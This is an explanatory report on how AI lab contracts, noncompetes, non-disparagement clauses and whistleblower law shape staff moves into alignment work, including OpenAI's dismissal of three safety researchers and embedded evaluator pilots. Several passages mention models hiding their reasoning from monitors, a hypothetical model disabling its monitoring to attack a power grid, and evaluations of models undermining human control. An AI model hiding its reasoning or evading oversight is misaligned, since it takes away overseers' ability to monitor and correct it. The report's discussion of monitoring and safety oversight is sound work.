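Observed job moves exclude people who considered leaving but stayed, although they are the ones a larger grant or salary might persuade to leave. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but risk contributing to enormous harm if they continue. Someone who stays because she thinks her presence makes the lab safer would not leave for more money, while a colleague who stays for unvested shares might leave if a funder replaced their value. People outside the company cannot tell which of these reasons keeps an employee there.

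## Contracts and law: what AI company staff may do outside their jobs

If an employee wants to leave a lab for alignment work, her contract may delay her departure or give the company a claim to her ideas. For example, an engineer who trains models at a frontier lab might want to enter an alignment prize at weekends, then spend a year on a grant, then join a nonprofit. Her legal position depends partly on whether she works in San Francisco, as many OpenAI and Anthropic staff do, or in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters.

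### Entering a prize at weekends

A lab can object to an engineer entering an alignment contest even if it has no rule about alignment. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2024) lists kinds of misconduct that staff can report. These include conflicts of interest, such as self-dealing and undisclosed activities or relationships, and breaches of a separate Conflict of Interest Policy. An engineer who entered a contest without telling anyone would be taking a risk that she could reduce by asking her manager first.

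Sourcegraph's *Outside Employment (Paid or Unpaid), Projects, and Potentially-Conflicting Activities* is an example of a fuller rule, although Sourcegraph is a software company, not a frontier lab. The company expects staff to treat their job as full-time, and it can discipline or eventually dismiss people whose outside activities harm their performance. It also prohibits any activity that creates an actual or apparent conflict of interest, such as working for a direct competitor.

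Under a rule like this, a short contest would probably cause little trouble. Holden Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours, or two or three weekends, on his proposals for ARC's contest. The sponsor might matter more than the subject. OpenAI helped fund AISI's Alignment Project, and if it also sponsored a prize, a DeepMind engineer who entered would be competing for a rival company's money.

OpenAI's policy also classes personal use of the company's information, resources or other property as theft. The engineer could still enter a contest like ARC's, which asked for written ideas. If a contest required her to train a model, she would have to pay for the computing herself and could not test her method on an unreleased model she uses at work, so she would lose much of her advantage over contestants from outside the labs.

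### Who owns a weekend idea

An invention assignment clause gives an employer ownership of what an employee creates. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 2870*, limits these clauses. The employer cannot use the clause to claim an invention that the employee developed entirely in her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. But the employer can claim the invention if it resulted from her work for the company, or if it relates to the company's business or its actual or "demonstrably anticipated" research.

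The exception for related research removes most of the protection for alignment work, and the protection is weakest at the companies that do the most of it. If an engineer at a lab with an alignment team spent her weekends developing a method for training models to answer truthfully, the method would almost certainly relate to the company's research. This is true even if her own job is unrelated, because the test concerns the employer's research. An engineer at a payments company would probably keep the rights to the same method.

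An employee who relies on section 2870 also bears the burden of proof, according to Micheli's *Employee Inventions in California* (2023). Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) adds that an employer may require her to disclose, in confidence, everything she invents while she works there. She may therefore have to show the lab her entry even if the lab cannot own it. The employer must tell her in writing that an assignment clause does not cover inventions protected by section 2870, as the Federal Circuit's *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020) explains.

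Some prize entries, such as an essay on why a training method fails or a task on which larger models do worse, may contain nothing patentable. An employee's contract could still cover them if it defines inventions broadly or has a separate term for software and written work.

Even if the lab never enforced its claim, the uncertainty could put her off. She gives up no salary by competing at weekends, so a dispute with her employer may be her biggest risk. A written waiver would remove that risk, and organisers could ask labs to sign a standard one before a contest opens. This would be a modest version of the 2022 suggestion to negotiate with the companies.

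### Confidentiality and publication review

Contest organisers often want to publish the best work, as the Inverse Scaling Prize's organisers did, but an employee cannot share what her employer requires her to keep confidential. Suppose she knows from an internal experiment that a popular alignment method stops working on larger models. This would help her choose a better approach, but she could not explain in her entry why she had rejected the popular one. If the result was a trade secret and she used it to develop her own method, she would also lose the protection of section 2870.

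Publication review, in which a company checks research before its staff release it, is a greater obstacle for people who already do alignment research at a lab, because their best prize entry would often be work they did for their job. Thomas Kwa had this concern when he joined OpenAI, and said he would probably leave his team if it could not publish.

DeepMind has tightened its publication rules, as the Financial Times first reported. DeepMind had been adding roughly twelve AI researchers and engineers for each one who left, but that ratio had fallen to about two to one, according to data from Zeki, which tracks where such people work (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers thought the stricter rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research. The ratio fell at about the same time as the rules tightened, but rivals were also offering very high pay,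 so the figures do not show how much the rules mattered.

Zeki's explanation is about research-minded staff in general and doesn't suggest that DeepMind singled out alignment papers. But a lab that delays commercially valuable results might well delay alignment papers too, since some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also has commercial value. Even a routine check could take too long for the engineer with a weekend project to enter a contest as short as ARC's.

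### Taking a grant

Prizes and grants have eligibility rules too. ARC did not allow Karnofsky, one of its board members, to win money in its contest. *AI safety prizes* suggests a prize that excludes work done inside frontier labs, which would rule out research by a lab's alignment team but not necessarily an engineer's weekend project. Other funders accept only certain kinds of applicants. To benefit from AISI's Challenge Fund, the engineer would first need to join a university or nonprofit.

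If a lab gives a researcher a year of unpaid leave, she remains an employee, and her contract's terms on confidentiality and inventions normally still apply. The lab could claim ownership of the alignment research she does that year, even if someone else paid for it. A funder that wants to publish the results should get the lab's written consent before the work begins.

If the engineer resigns instead, her unvested shares usually expire. A leaked separation agreement from OpenAI allows exceptions only if the company has agreed to them in writing. But ownership of her later work becomes much clearer. In *Whitewater*, a company claimed patents on the work of a former employee, Alleshouse, under his employment agreement. The lower court ruled for the company, but the Federal Circuit reversed because the assignment was invalid under California law, as Manatt's *California Law* explains. A former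 employer in California therefore cannot use such a clause to claim what the engineer invents after she leaves. It may still own an idea she had while she worked there, so she would do well to keep dated notes.

In London she might also have to wait before starting the grant. Most employees have to work through a notice period after resigning. On garden leave, the company pays her but does not let her work for anyone else. Six months of garden leave would use up half of a one-year grant with fixed dates. She would also still be an employee during those months, so the company might claim ideas she had then. A funder can avoid shortening the grant by letting her choose the start date, which costs much less than replacing her lost shares.

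### Noncompetes in California and Britain

A noncompete bars a former employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, in the version in force since January 2024, makes a noncompete in an employment contract void "no matter how narrowly tailored", apart from a few exceptions in the same chapter. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16600*, the section also covers contracts that the worker did not sign. If a lab gave METR computing credits on condition that METR did not hire the lab's staff, that condition might therefore be void too.

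British law allows noncompetes within limits. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that a clause is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. A court is likely to accept a clause longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. The law sets no maximum length, and employers do not have to pay people during the restriction, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*.

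DeepMind's noncompetes became a public issue in spring 2025. Drawing on Business Insider and other reports, TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described clauses that kept some staff, especially those working on Gemini models, from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months. Some senior researchers had to take a full year of paid garden leave. One former employee pointed out that few companies want to hire someone who cannot start for a year.

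Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape these terms, and that they also asked him for jobs. As a senior manager at a rival, he stood to benefit if they could leave more easily.

Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Whether the contracts are in line with the market depends on which market is used for comparison. The Department for Business and Trade puts the typical British noncompete at about six months, half as long as DeepMind's longest restriction. But DeepMind's paid year is fairly generous compared with hedge fund contracts. The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) reports that portfolio managers at top London funds often have to wait 18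 months to two years before joining a competitor.

Employees rarely find out whether a court would consider their clause reasonable. The losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs. In a YouGov survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, about half the respondents thought their employer would probably enforce a noncompete. The department worries that people obey even clauses that are probably unenforceable. Someone who wrongly believes her contract bars her from all AI work might not apply to a nonprofit.

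### Moves to nonprofits

The reports on DeepMind describe restrictions on joining rivals, and the department defines noncompetes in terms of a "competing business". By that definition, a university or charity that publishes alignment research is not normally a competitor. Garden leave, however, blocks every new job, so a senior DeepMind researcher who must take a year of it might have to wait as long to join a nonprofit as to join OpenAI.

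| Term | Move to a rival lab | Move to an alignment nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Delays it | Delays it |
| Garden leave | Delays it | Delays it |
| Noncompete in Britain | Can block it for a time, if reasonable | Usually no effect |
| Noncompete in California | Void | Void |
| Confidentiality | Continues after she leaves | Continues after she leaves |

Employers may shorten a restriction for someone who is leaving the industry. The Irish Times reports that Greg Wilk, the chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, had an 18-month noncompete, which his former employer reduced to six months of garden leave because he was changing industry. An alignment researcher could ask for similar treatment, but her old employer might be less willing because she would still be working on AI.

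Some safety organisations are harder to classify as competitors or non-competitors. METR does not sell AI models, but some of its researchers work inside frontier labs, so DeepMind could argue that a former employee who joined METR might take its secrets to a rival. Josh Engels moved from DeepMind to METR, but his contract is not public, so it's unclear what restrictions he had. A start-up that sells safety tools to AI companies looks more like a competitor than METR does.

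An unpaid noncompete could help a nonprofit recruit. Suppose a London researcher must wait a year before joining a rival that would pay her £1M a year, and a nonprofit offers her £300,000. If she could join the rival immediately, a year at the nonprofit would cost her £700,000 in lost pay. Under the noncompete, her alternative is a year without pay, so the nonprofit job leaves her £300,000 better off, and she can still join the rival afterwards. A funder could offer one-year fellowships to such researchers. These would not suit anyone on paid garden leave, who already has an income and is not allowed to take another job.

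It is unclear how many people such a fellowship could attract. Fortune reported that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year covered by Zeki's figures went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Noncompetes evidently did not stop them, though some may have waited for theirs to expire. Others probably worked in California, where noncompetes are unenforceable.

Moving to California might also free someone who signed a noncompete in London. A DeepMind researcher who joined METR's technical staff in Berkeley would probably have to move there anyway. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, as published by Public.Law, makes a void noncompete unenforceable regardless of where the employee signed it. But a year after the rule took effect, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted that no Californian appeal court had interpreted it, and its reach over contracts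 from elsewhere was uncertain. The rule also may not release the researcher from a notice period or garden leave, during which she would still be employed in Britain.

### Possible changes to British law

Twenty-two founders and executives, several from AI start-ups, asked the British government in September 2026 to ban lengthy restrictions on former employees and to curb long notice periods and garden leave. According to Koopman (2026), *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, they argued that no company wants to give up such terms while its competitors keep them. On 9 October, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation on noncompetes.

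The government confirmed in the November Budget that the reforms would apply to the whole economy, but it had not yet chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold (A&O Shearman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The law firm expects the government to look at notice periods and garden leave as well. Ministers plan to set out a detailed position in early 2027, before they legislate, according to Withers' *UK Autumn 2026 Budget* (2026).

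A ban that covered only noncompetes could make it harder for alignment nonprofits in London to recruit. DeepMind staff could join rival labs sooner, so fewer would have a reason to consider a nonprofit in the meantime. The Department for Business and Trade also recognises that employers may use garden leave instead. More garden leave would delay moves to nonprofits, which noncompetes now allow. But the department says companies might also respond by withholding deferred pay from people who join a competitor. This would make nonprofits relatively more attractive, since people who joined them would keep the money.

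### Whether labs have banned alignment work

No frontier lab is known to forbid staff from working on alignment in their own time. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because many employment contracts and internal policies are private. Managers could also refuse individual requests without outsiders hearing about it.

The known restrictions are general rather than aimed at alignment work. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy could apply to an alignment prize, but also to an undisclosed consulting business. DeepMind's noncompetes cover moves to commercial rivals, and nobody has reported that it introduced them because alignment funders were hiring its staff. DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause, which Google says it will ease for new hires, restricts criticism rather than research (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026).

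These general rules may make a specific ban unnecessary. A lab that wanted to keep an engineer out of an alignment contest could refuse permission, claim ownership of her entry or object that it contained confidential information. It could do any of these without announcing that it opposed alignment research. The commenter who predicted a ban hoped for publicity, but private refusals would attract little of it.

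Labs also have reasons not to impose a ban. They employ alignment researchers and fund some outside alignment research, and many of their staff worry about the risks of AI. A ban might cause some of those people to leave. Labs have had little reason to risk that so far, because the prizes have been too small to draw many engineers away from their work.

A funder that offered a much larger prize could learn more by asking entrants from AI companies whether they had sought their employers' permission and what the reply was. Refusals alone would not show hostility to alignment, because some companies may refuse nearly all outside work. The evidence for the predicted ban would be much stronger if a lab let its engineers enter other programming contests at weekends but refused comparable requests for alignment prizes.

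## Disputes over staff who criticise employers or work with outside safety groups

The public disputes between frontier labs and their staff have been about employees who criticised their employer or worked closely with outside safety groups. No alignment prize or grant is known to have caused one. The disputes still matter to funders because MATS relies partly on mentors who work at labs, METR needs the help of lab staff to investigate incidents, and someone who leaves a lab for a nonprofit may want to publish findings that embarrass the company.

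### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause bars someone from criticising a company, sometimes for life. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement containing such a clause, and that those who refused could lose even their vested shares. At Anthropic's listing price, similar terms would have put about $2M more at risk for the hypothetical researcher with 48,000 options, because the vested half could also be lost.

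Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up his shares so he could criticise the company. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had increasing influence over what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

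After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. He may have signed them without reading the clause, so it remains unclear what he knew. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

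The agreement could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares. Someone who expects to lose most of her savings by speaking will probably say nothing, and the company then has no reason to carry out the threat. Nobody knows how many former employees stayed silent for this reason.

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, often called "right to warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but offering few details. Confidentiality agreements may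 explain why, but without more detail readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in spring 2024 for alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

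On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and staff can read it to catch misbehaviour. A model that does more of its reasoning internally is harder to monitor.

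*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, had brought him in as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

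On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. About a week later managers called them into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

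| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating with METR or another third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | The same |
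| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI never removed access she no longer needed, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their own attempts to get companies to cooperate. Greenblatt also denied being the source. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

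OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published evidence for this, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

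In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three lost their jobs at the same hour. But a single leak investigation could have uncovered several unrelated violations. His argument is strongest in Wang's case, since OpenAI says it had no problem with her access to the inbox and has not said publicly what else she did.

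Zvi Mowshowitz, who co-founded the AI Alignment Prize, was also sceptical of OpenAI on his blog, but he accepted that a company with good reasons might have legal and ethical grounds to keep them private. The first statement could describe anything from firing whistleblowers to firing people for misconduct that no employer could tolerate. Disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, because neither side can easily show what the researchers wrote.

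OpenAI does not seem to have fired anyone for public criticism alone. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace of AI development, and no mass dismissals have been reported. The three had unusually close contact with outside groups, so the case suggests that such contact can be riskier than signing a petition. It does not prove that OpenAI objected to the safety work itself, since the company had assigned Korbak to work with METR.

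Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what each dismissed researcher had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

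Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, staff could raise the problem internally but could not get the company to fix it before the attack.

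### DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at DeepMind began over military contracts rather than alignment research. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he said it contained no exception for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally raised this in September without result.

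Some current employees in Britain then checked their contracts and found the same clause. The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two employees. Its article, summarised in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, quotes one employee as saying that the public often learns about the harms of AI only when staff speak out.

Google gave way in part. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A few days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer banned criticism after employment. Existing contracts are unchanged, and staff want Google to amend those too, because an internal promise gives them less legal certainty than a new contract would.

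It is unclear how many people signed the clause, whether Google ever threatened anyone with it, and how much of it a court would uphold. Unlike the OpenAI agreement, it is not reported to put vested shares at risk. An employee who broke it would mainly risk a lawsuit or damage to her career.

The non-disparagement clause could affect alignment research more directly than DeepMind's noncompetes do. A researcher who leaves DeepMind for a nonprofit might test several companies' models for deception. If Google's model did worst, publishing the results might count as criticism of Google. She could drop Google's model from the study or ask a colleague to publish the results without her name. Funders of evaluations of AI companies should therefore ask new staff about old non-disparagement clauses as well as noncompetes.

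### What whistleblower law covers

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a worker's agreement with an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety, or another listed failure. The law applies whether or not the contract mentions it, so the missing exception in Kirsch's agreement would not have removed his rights. The omission could still mislead employees who read only the contract.

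The law is easier to use for reports to an employer or regulator than for public statements. Someone who goes to a newspaper or nonprofit generally has to meet further conditions, such as having a good reason not to raise the matter internally and acting reasonably.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion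 of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

If a safety researcher at OpenAI found that a model had disabled its monitoring and could attack a power grid, SB 53 would probably protect her for telling the attorney general. It probably would not protect her for asking a friend at Redwood Research whether a new training method might make such behaviour harder to detect, because she would have no specific danger to report yet and Redwood is not on the law's list of recipients for protected reports.

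Ordinary research collaboration is much more like the second case. Researchers exchange unfinished ideas over months, often to find out whether a danger exists. They also need to discuss technical details, which companies are most likely to regard as confidential. If Balesni sent Greenblatt a proposal for an industry agreement, he was asking for comments on a policy, not reporting wrongdoing. A lab employee who asked an outside expert to comment on a prize entry would not be reporting wrongdoing either.

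SB 53 might be more likely to protect Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring than his messages to outsiders, but it is uncertain whether those warnings described a specific enough danger to qualify. To win a case under the law, he would have to show that a protected warning had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could examine the internal evidence that OpenAI has declined to publish.

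### Company secrets and fear of speaking

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its information. A rival that learned the design of its next model could save months of work. Insiders can also be a threat. In October 2026 American prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Employees had worried that too many people could read the company's source code. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage.

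These threats justify controls on who can see and share secrets. They also explain why disappearing messages alarmed investigators, since an outsider's assurance that he received nothing confidential is hard to check once the messages are gone. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as a basic security measure. Both points are reasonable and support a rule specifying an approved channel for outside contact and how long to keep the records. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

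A rule about channels would not resolve the harder conflict over how much outsiders may learn about the design of the models. OpenAI's head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic also tells staff not to share model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. Yet an outsider may need to know the architecture to judge whether a new model will hide its reasoning. Balesni could propose an industry agreement without revealing company secrets, but outsiders would need to see some of those secrets to verify that companies were keeping it.

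The evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from people with a stake in the disputes. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening. Liguori said people at Google feared retaliation. These fears are plausible, especially at OpenAI, where staff do not know what the three researchers did wrong and so cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same. But nobody has published a survey of lab staff or a count of how often they contacted outside groups before and after the dismissals.

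Employees' fear of retaliation could harm alignment research more than an explicit ban, because a ban would make clear which activities are safe. An engineer who has to guess may stop mentoring a MATS fellow, decline to review a grant proposal or avoid asking METR about a job, even if the company would have allowed all three.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The same companies have promised outsiders more access. On 12 September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to place independent evaluators inside the company and would give them "employee-like access".

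Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four narrower pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The terms of the other two are reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

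| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions for customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR proposed |
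| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on talking to staff matter most here. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who feared for her job could not use this channel without OpenAI finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

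OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements because the industry has no standards for them yet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. That accord calls for independent assessment of safety controls, which is less than Altman had promised. Still, the pilots give outsiders access to unreleased models and training data, which most nonprofits could not buy. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but it did not.

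Such access could also make jobs at evaluators more attractive to lab staff. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods. If these delay moves between OpenAI and the evaluators, they could discourage people from using a job at METR as a route into OpenAI, but could also make it harder for METR to hire OpenAI staff.

Apollo's agreement may provide better evidence about restrictions on staff than the disputes have so far. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's first reports should therefore give some idea of how often OpenAI refuses to confirm what its staff were willing to tell an outside group.
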